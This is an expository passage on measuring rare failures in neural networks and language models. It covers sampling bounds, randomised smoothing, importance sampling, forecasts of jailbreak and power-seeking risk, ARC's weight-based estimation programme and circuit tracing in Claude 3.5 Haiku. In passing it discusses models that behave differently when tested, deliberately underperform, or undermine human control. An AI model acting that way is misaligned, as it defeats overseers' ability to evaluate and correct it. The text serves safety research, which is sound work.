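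The rule also assumes that the model stays the same. Developers update their models and the instructions and tools around them, and strictly speaking, the count has to restart after each change. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. Retraining is more drastic than a bug fix because it can alter every weight.

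The bound also depends on how well the person or program checking the answers detects failures. If the checker detects only one failure in ten, the bound on the true rate is 30/N. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, such as a plausible but invented reference, testing gives no bound on that kind. A checker can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, it will produce 100 alarms in a million tests, and someone has to review them to find out whether any are genuine.

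Finally, distribution shift can make the failure rate in use differ from the rate in the test. The effect of a small shift is limited, because if no input is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in the test. For a chatbot, however, r has no practical limit. Once someone publishes a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, thousands of people may send it, although no tester would have drawn it in a billion attempts. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to transfer a reliability figure from one environment to another, and for language models this remains the weakest point of any claim based on sampling.

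### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the last problem because the tester draws random noise instead of random inputs. It turns an image classifier into a smoothed classifier. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

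Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

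Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when r is small compared with σ. For any original network, this move cannot reduce the probability of the top answer below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) or raise that of the runner-up above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These limits are equal when r = R, so the top answer remains the most probable for any r below R.

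Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 3.81σ. A hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about half, so a much larger radius requires more noise.

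More noise makes the images harder to recognise. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied the method to ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 percent of photographs correctly, and 49 percent were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. At σ = 1, it labelled 44 percent correctly, and 12 percent were both correct and certified at a radius of 3. Both radii are small for a whole image. In a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, a radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by about a third of one brightness level out of 255, and a radius of 3 allows a change of about two levels.

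Like a verifier's result, the certificate covers every image within the radius, but it holds with high confidence instead of certainty. It needs no assumption about which images people will submit, because the tester chooses the noise and can draw independent samples from the right distribution. The method treats the network as a black box, so it can handle networks far too large for branch and bound. Its main limitation is that it certifies only the smoothed classifier, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy that version, which is less accurate and needs many runs per image. Researchers have adapted the method to text by randomly deleting or replacing words, but the certificate then covers only changes to a few words, and a paraphrase may change all of them.

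### Bounds from the training data

Generalisation bounds try to do without a separate test. They limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. One classical version relies on compression. If a developer can describe the trained network in K bits, using a code chosen before training, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2N))

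where N is the number of independent training examples. A short description helps because there are few short descriptions, and so few chances for one of them to fit the training data by luck.

Suppose a language model has 20 training tokens per weight, a common ratio, and can be described with 4 bits per weight. If the tokens were independent, the square root would be 0.26, so the model's error in predicting the next token could be at most 26 percentage points higher on new text than on its training text. This limit is the same for models of any size, because the number of weights cancels out. Real tokens depend on the ones before them. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) derives a tighter bound that allows for this dependence and takes account of how much the loss varies. Its limit on the gap between training and new text shrinks as models grow.

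Such results help to explain why large models do more than memorise, but they give weaker guarantees than an ordinary test. A million independent test predictions would be enough to estimate the same error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. Both methods concern average error over text like the training data, so they provide very little information about rare failures.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

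Importance sampling is an old method for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, rather than from the real distribution p, and weights each failure x by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change. The average weight, counting passes as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under p.

If an output above 4 counts as a failure for the same single neuron, a test with 10,000 ordinary samples finds no failure about 73 percent of the time. A tester who already knows where the failures are can move the centre of the input's bell curve from 0 to 4. Half of the samples are then failures, and 10,000 samples estimate the true failure rate with a standard error of about 2 percent of that rate.

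Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probability that a model's top prediction is a particular token, when that probability is very small. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token is independent of the others. They measured the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

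One form of importance sampling uses gradients to estimate, for each position separately, how much each possible token tends to raise the target output's score, and then samples the helpful tokens more often. Another form uses a random walk that changes one token at a time and favours changes that raise the score, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

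The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, observe the network's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from them instead of looking for a failing input. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, treats them as independent, and combines every observed a with every observed b. This turns 65,000 runs into 4.3 billion artificial samples, some of which may produce the target even though no real run did.

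The table shows the average loss for each method. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The first row, which uses a single best guess for all targets, represents ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
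| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. The random walk overtook the gradient method as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more interaction between tokens in larger models. The estimates were still rough. In a separate scoring by squared logarithmic error, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5 on the four-layer model, compared with 14 for the constant guess.

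Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets in the same distribution. A developer worried about a real failure would not have such probabilities. The inputs were also artificial, and the "failure" was a single token, whereas a harmful plan may span thousands of tokens.

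The two approaches rely on different assumptions about the unseen tail. Importance sampling needs q to reach every region that contains a substantial share of the failures. Suppose failures have a total probability of 10⁻⁶, split equally between two regions, and the search finds only the first. The estimate will almost always be 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the samples will not show that it is too low. The estimator is unbiased only because a very rare draw from the second region produces an enormous overestimate.

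Quadratic logit decomposition assumes that the two parts of the activations are independent, which a lack of correlation does not ensure. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy improved but then levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption limits it. They remain interested in extrapolation because searching for an input is sometimes impractical. For example, if a network computed a cryptographic hash, finding an input with a particular output would be infeasible, but one could still estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

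### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues extrapolate over the inputs instead of the activations. A language model chooses its words at random, so a prompt that it refuses once may succeed on another attempt. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model produces a particular harmful behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a specific sentence, this takes a single forward pass, because the model assigns a probability to every token and the product of these is the probability of the sentence. They can therefore measure probabilities as low as one in a billion without sampling that many responses.

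They then ask how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

−ln Q(n) ≈ c n^(−k)

for large n, with constants c and k that depend on the model and the behaviour. Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in a small test. For example, if −ln Q is 20 for 100 prompts and 14 for 1,000, it shrinks by 30 percent with each factor of ten. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is then 6.9, a probability of about 0.001. If the true shrinkage were 40 percent, the probability would be 0.0065. Small errors in the slope grow quickly, and ten data points do not determine a slope very well.

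The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of just the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. For safety, that difference may matter more than the average error, because underestimates make a model seem safer than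 it is.

Other forecasts were more accurate. Forecasts of the fraction of prompts that would exceed a given risk were off by about 0.8 powers of ten on average, against 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as useful if it contained a keyword. Forecasts of the worst prompt's success rate were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75 percent of them correctly predicted whether that rate would exceed one half. A third set of experiments used 100,000 prompts, each describing a job and personality for the model, and tested whether the model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points. Developers most need a forecast when no description in the small test has made the bad answer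 the likelier one, and in those cases the average error rose to 14 points.

The forecasts covered at most three powers of ten, because checking them required running the larger set too. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but have not tested this. They also did not study changes in the distribution of prompts, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

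The longer the extrapolation, the more it depends on the rarest prompts behaving like more extreme versions of the fairly rare ones. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A sample of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly not include the phrase, so its ten highest probabilities will describe the tail of ordinary prompts, however well the curve fits. Importance sampling would find the phrase only if partial versions of it already raised the score, so that the search could approach it gradually. Wu and Hilton hope that estimates deduced from a network's internal structure could detect such a failure even if no one has found an input that triggers it.

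## Calculating average behaviour from the weights instead of sampling

Hilton helps to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose main research programme is making estimates of this kind. ARC wants an algorithm that calculates a particular network's average output from its weights and a description of its inputs, without running the network. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average is the failure rate. In the long run, ARC wants to know whether there are unusual situations in which a highly capable AI system would undermine human control. Tests may miss these situations, because such a system might recognise that it is being tested.

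The average needed here is over inputs, with the weights fixed. Infinite-width theory usually fixes the input and averages over random weights, and Wu and colleagues note that research on wide random networks has dealt almost entirely with that case. The two averages can differ even in a toy network that outputs w ReLU(x), where w is initialized at random with mean zero. Averaged over w, the output is zero for every x. If w = 2, however, the average over standard normal inputs is 2 × 0.399 = 0.798. Physicists call the average over weights "annealed" and the average for fixed weights "quenched".

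### The presumption of independence

A practical calculation cannot track every relationship between neurons, so it needs a default assumption about the ones it leaves out. ARC assumes that quantities are independent until there is a reason to connect them. An algorithm that works this way is called a heuristic estimator.

Mathematicians have long reasoned like this about prime numbers. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If N and N + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,200 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 2. But N + 2 is odd whenever N is odd, and their remainders after division by 3, 5 and so on are also linked. Including these links raises the estimate to about 8,250, close to the true number of 8,169.

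ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives an even simpler example, a logical circuit that computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each x is a fair coin toss. The inputs in each pair are both 1 with probability 1/4, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 1/8, because x₂ belongs to both pairs.

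These estimates can be too high or too low, so they are not bounds. A new argument can move them in either direction, whereas a correct proof stays correct. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which Mark Xu discussed in an interview with Filan (2023), poses the problem of making such reasoning mathematically precise. Because an estimator doesn't have to prove its result, it can assume that small unexplained terms mostly cancel, which the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues could not do.

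### Corrections to a bell curve

For a neuron's total, the usual starting assumption is a bell curve. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs, and let

z = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

The mean of z is 0, and its standard deviation σ is 0.826. If z were normally distributed, the average of ReLU(z) would be σ/√(2π) = 0.329.

The exact answer is lower. Since z is symmetric around zero, the average of ReLU(z) is half the average of |z|. Both inputs are negative a quarter of the time, and then z is exactly 0. Half the time only one input is positive, and |z| averages 0.798. In the remaining quarter both are positive, and |z| averages 0.661. The average of ReLU(z) is therefore

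½(½ × 0.798 + ¼ × 0.661) = 0.282

The bell curve gives an answer 17 percent too high because it has no spike at zero. Cumulants describe such departures from a bell curve. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, the second is its variance, and the third measures how lopsided it is. The fourth is

κ₄ = E[(z − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴

where μ is the mean, and it is positive when extreme values are more common than under a bell curve with the same variance. For an exact bell curve, the third cumulant and all higher ones are zero. Here the third is zero by symmetry and the fourth is 0.559. When the mean is zero, the fourth cumulant changes the estimate to

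E[ReLU(z)] ≈ (σ/√(2π))(1 − κ₄/(24σ⁴))

which is 0.313. This removes about a third of the error, and further cumulants would supply further corrections.

The error also shrinks when a neuron adds up many inputs. Cumulants of independent quantities add, so if we add m independent copies of z and divide by √m, the variance stays the same while the fourth cumulant falls to 0.559/m. With ten copies, made from 20 neurons, the plain bell-curve estimate is about 0.5 percent too high. This makes wide networks the natural place to try this method.

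### From one layer to the next

Neurons in the same layer share inputs, so an estimator also has to track how they vary together. Second-order cumulants include the covariance of each pair of neurons, and higher-order cumulants capture relationships among three or more neurons that covariances miss. Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

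If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. Multiplication by a table of weights W changes the list of means μ and the table of covariances Σ by exact rules:

μ → Wμ
Σ → WΣWᵀ

Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one copy of W for each neuron involved.

The ReLU step requires approximation. For each neuron, the bell-curve formulas give a new mean and variance. For two neurons with a small covariance C, the new covariance is approximately

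pᵢ pⱼ C

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities that their totals are positive. A small change in a total affects the output only when the total is positive, so on average only a fraction pᵢ of it gets through. With means of 0, variances of 1 and C = 0.1, the rule gives 0.025, and the exact value for bell curves is 0.0258.

The same rule fails badly for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. With C = 1 it gives 0.25 instead of 0.341. In a wide random network of width n, the typical covariance between different neurons shrinks as 1/√n, so the rule becomes more accurate for pairs as width grows. The variances and the errors in them do not shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants that include the same neuron more than once. When they removed this refinement and a related one, wider networks no longer gave smaller errors.

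The user chooses the highest cumulant order, K, to track. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 distinct second-order cumulants, 2.8 million of third order and 183 million of fourth order, so the resources needed for greater accuracy grow quickly. Wu and colleagues reduced them by storing the largest tables in compressed form.

### Faster than sampling on random networks

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues proved that this method can beat sampling on plain feedforward networks, also called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, with random weights. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² forward passes of about n² operations each. The two running times grow as

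sampling: n²/ε²
cumulant propagation: n/ε²

so the new method is faster by a factor of n, apart from a constant that the theorem does not specify.

The theorem assumes that the depth is fixed while the width grows, that the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and that the inputs are standard normal. The target ε² must be no larger than about 1/n² and must shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The activation function must be a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof. The theorem bounds only the average error over random weights, so the error on a particular network could be much larger.

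Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks 4 to 256 neurons wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random starts for each setting. They treated the average of 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion) as the true value and compared methods that used the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers, width 256 | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
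| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads samples more evenly, was only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimates worse.

The method's main weakness is that its error seems to grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. With K = 4, going from four layers to eight would then multiply the error by 16, while the error of sampling does not grow with depth. Using fewer operations also does not always make the method faster. On real chips, it still did better than sampling with two hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it often did worse overall. The code is not optimised,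 and Wu and colleagues expect that more engineering would close much of the gap.

A tester who averages 10,000 outputs can calculate a standard error from those same outputs, whatever network produced them, but cumulant propagation gives an estimate without an error bar. For random networks, the theorem and the experiments show how large the error tends to be. For any other network, the user would have to check the estimate against sampling, which is impossible for events too rare to sample.

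### Rare events and training

ARC most wants to replace sampling for rare events. To test a method on such events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in four-layer networks with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, so that the average output is a probability. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take.

With this budget, sampling could detect probabilities only down to 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30 percent at probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000, and remained the best method down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than the sampling limit. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero. A rival method that fitted a bell curve to sampled totals, much like the simpler form of activation extrapolation, did worse, mostly because it ignored the third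 and higher cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant from samples helped, but calculating it from the weights was more accurate.

This success concerns a mild kind of rare event. In these networks, a total exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to push it in the same direction, and low-order cumulants describe that well. The experiment does not test the different kind of tail found in a trained network that fails on one particular phrase.

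A formula-based estimate can also replace sampled examples in training, because one can calculate its gradient. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide this way to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, both with four hidden layers. With about the same computation per step, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to cancel, while errors in the calculated estimate can keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

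Training of this kind could still be valuable for safety. If a disastrous event occurs on one input in ten million, a training run with a million examples has about a 90 percent chance of never including it. In that case the gradient contains no information about the event. An accurate estimate would include the event's contribution to the loss, and training on that estimate could make the event less likely before anyone had seen it happen.

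### A contest on deeper networks

ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd turned the same estimation problem into a public contest in 2026. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

In Phase 1, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the computing budget allowed about 65,000 forward passes. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2, which closed to entries on 17 October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to help methods like cumulant propagation. This reduced the ratio of depth to width, L/n, which governs the conjectured error, from 1/8 to 1/64.

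The Phase 1 result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a fixed depth and a growing width, but it shows that sampling is still hard to beat on deep networks of moderate width, even when the weights are random. Large language models are much wider than the contest networks, so a poor result at width 256 is weak evidence of how the method would scale to them. A more serious obstacle is that their weights are trained rather than random.

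### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that the success on wide random networks is an instance of something much more general. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for every network design there is an estimator that does at least as well as sampling, if it has a suitable explanation of the weights. In its simplest form, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² forward passes, and its error must satisfy

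(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

which is the expected squared error of averaging 1/ε² random outputs. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces its answer from the structure of the network.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. To close it, ARC gives the network a second input that represents a question about its behaviour. The explanation must be fixed before the question is drawn at random, and the estimator must match sampling on average over the questions. The explanation usually can't list all the answers, because the list would be too long.

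ARC's argument for the principle is that a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, while a simple calculation predicts 50 percent. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If an explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, an estimator can run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. If the outputs follow no further pattern, checking every combination is the best anyone can do. ARC therefore aims only to match sampling in general, but hopes to beat it on trained networks, which have more structure.

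Analysing the weights could greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, but about 3 million runs are enough for a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities.

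The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three hold, the probability of a catastrophe is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate. The trigger would raise the probability of each condition by only 0.1 percent, far too little to detect with 3 million samples. An explanation would have to rule out such triggers by analysing the network.

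### Explanations that no person can read

ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation might be as large as the network and consist of billions of entries in a formal language, each recording, say, that three particular neurons tend to be active together. But an algorithm could use every entry to correct its estimate, just as the fourth cumulant corrected the average of ReLU(z).

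This approach could work even if Lillicrap and Kording are right to suspect that trained networks have no short description, because its explanations can be long. It also changes the purpose of understanding a network, which becomes estimating how it behaves. In a discussion below the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who now leads ARC, considered a chess program that deliberately plays badly in some positions. The estimator would never report that the program was not trying, but it would give a lower estimate of the program's chance of winning in those positions, without anyone having to play the games.

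That number may be enough for a safety decision. But the people responsible could not check the reasoning by reading it, so they would need reasons to trust the estimator and the process that produced the explanation. ARC's principle does not require the estimator to verify that an explanation is true. ARC argues that this is acceptable if a trusted algorithm builds the explanation during training and has its own guarantee of average accuracy.

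### From random weights to trained ones

So far, the guarantees cover only networks with random weights, but deployed networks are trained, and training can create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose a and b are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a network computes c = ab. Any two of these numbers are uncorrelated, yet the product abc is always 1. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances would estimate the average of abc as 0.

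ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is explaining a random network, and the inductive step is updating the explanation after every training step so that it still captures the important higher-order relationships. In one version of the principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes about as long. If this worked, adding safety analysis would roughly double the compute needed for training.

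The 2025 post describes a first attempt on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work, because training might make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the network, up to its last activation function, with a polynomial and stores the coefficients as the explanation. The cumulants of the output are then infinite sums built from those coefficients. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, an algorithm can approximate the sums by brute force. For less extreme widths, ARC had made partial progress on a faster method, but it had not tested the approach in practice.

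Even small networks are difficult to understand when their weights are fully trained. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection published in January 2026, contains networks with fewer than 1,500 weights that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC discussed three of them in detail and fully understood the smallest but not the largest. Later that year, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. One commenter replied that a tool had calculated the exact accuracy of a 432-weight AlgZoo model from its weights, but the tool's code is not public.

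David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, became sceptical of the programme and explained why in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, Matolcsi argues that any method for finding explanations needs a way to divide a limited computing budget among the many things it could explain, and considers this problem crucial, extremely hard and unsolved.

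The posts came out before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, which sets a target for how good an explanation has to be but does not provide a way to choose what to include. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 167 billion groups of three, and an explanation of manageable size can mention only a tiny fraction of them. Matolcsi's objection stands until ARC has a method for picking the right ones.

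### What counts as mechanistic

ARC says it cannot define "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, a simple argument puts its average output at 0, and 100 random runs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation of these outputs would use 1 for the 100 inputs checked and keep 0 for the rest, giving an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001.

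That answer looks absurd, and it is if the network always outputs 1. ARC replies that the pattern must in that case have a short explanation, and that an estimator should not rely on the pattern until it has that explanation. The rule is meant for networks that might behave well only when observed. ARC also applies it to the parts of a network. The estimator may choose at random which parts to examine, as long as it does not assume that the rest are similar.

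In practice, it is still unclear which methods count as mechanistic. For activation functions other than ReLU, Wu and colleagues calculated some one-dimensional averages by evaluating the function at 100 chosen points, and they conceded that this step is arguably not mechanistic. Such cases make little difference to the measured accuracy, which anyone can compare with sampling. They matter more for the principle, because it is a conjecture that is hard to prove or refute while "mechanistic" is undefined.

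### Networks that hide their structure

Cryptography poses a more fundamental problem. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. ARC describes this as a way of scrambling a program so that no efficient analysis of the code reveals anything beyond what the program does on each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, examining them would be no better than running the network, and nobody could find a helpful explanation even if one existed.

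ARC's reply is to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, before anything can conceal it. This is why the explaining algorithm has to run alongside training. The approach makes sense for a developer who controls the whole process, but a regulator or customer who receives only the finished weights can't use it. A guarantee based on the training history would require developers to save that history or do the analysis themselves.

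### Inputs from the real world

The theorem assumes inputs that follow a simple formula, but chatbot users can send anything. We cannot deduce from the weights how often people ask for help with homework. ARC accepts that this has to come from data, and argues that sampling is safe there because the outside world, unlike a trained model, has not gone through an optimisation process that might make samples from it misleading. Deliberately poisoned data is the exception.

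The proposed method uses samples to learn the input distribution and then calculates the network's average output over it. Suppose that a single ReLU neuron receives inputs from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which happens to be 0. Averaging the outputs on T samples gives a mean squared error of 0.341/T. Estimating the mean of the inputs and putting it into the exact formula for the average output gives about 0.25/T. The second method needs about 27 percent fewer samples for the same accuracy, although its error shrinks at the same rate.

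The gain depends on the inputs following a bell curve. If they don't, the second method converges to the wrong answer, while the plain average still converges to the right one. Modelling real prompts would require a large learned model, and errors in how likely it makes rare prompts would carry over into any estimate of rare failures. Distribution shift remains a problem, though a good estimator could recalculate the failure rate for many hypothetical distributions without new data for each.

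### How likely the programme is to succeed

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduces the programme to two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, so if training can produce a behaviour, a similar search can explain it. Christiano considers the first bet very likely to be right and gives the second a less than even chance.

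The history of mathematics gives some support to both bets, since people have eventually explained most of the patterns they found by hand. It is weaker evidence for the second bet, because training finds patterns in trillions of weights and nobody has explained those using comparable resources. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

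## Measurements inside large language models

ARC's methods do not yet work on trained language models, so researchers have to measure what happens inside these models. They record a model's internal activity on chosen inputs, fit a simpler description to the recordings, and alter the activity to see whether the output changes as the description predicts. They call this mechanistic interpretability.

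Researchers often describe the results as mechanisms, in which one part of the model represents Texas and another retrieves its capital. The evidence for these descriptions is numerical and statistical. Researchers choose the prompts, fit the description to a finite sample of text, name the parts by reading examples, and test the description on a limited number of further prompts. The resulting mechanism is an estimate, and other samples or settings may give a different one.

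### From neurons to features

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the neurons' activity is (1, 0). The dot product of this activity with each direction is 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. Each concept can be read correctly if it occurs alone. If the first two occur together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot product for each of them is about 0.5 instead of 1. The first neuron is hard to interpret by itself because all three concepts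 change its activity.

Researchers call such directions features and search for them by training a second network. This can be a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features, or a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, also using few features at a time.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method based on transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, applied the method in case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. One case study examined how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state first, or it might have memorised a similar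 sentence.

The team began by training a transcoder to imitate Haiku's neurons. If x is the activity entering a layer, the values of that layer's features are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

where W_enc is a table of fitted weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A weighted sum of the features from this layer and all earlier ones then predicts the output of the layer's neurons. Training minimised the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty for active features. The finished transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised error was 21.7 percent.

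For each prompt, the team added error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder and the real neurons. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at their values in Haiku. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but only because of the error terms.

With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is easy to calculate. A feature s with activity aₛ adds

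aₛ × wₛₜ

to the total entering a later feature t, where wₛₜ is the combined weight of all the direct paths between them. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activity 3 and a weight of 0.8 into a "Texas" feature, another feature adds 0.5, and an error term adds 0.6. The total is 3.5, and 17 percent of it has no explanation. An attribution graph is the network of all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the chosen token.

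Such a graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The team removed the least influential parts, named the remaining features by reading text that activated them, and grouped similar ones. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both routes lead to "say Austin". There is also a shortcut that skips the intermediate step.

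The graph describes the substitute model, so the team also intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This last result is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain it.

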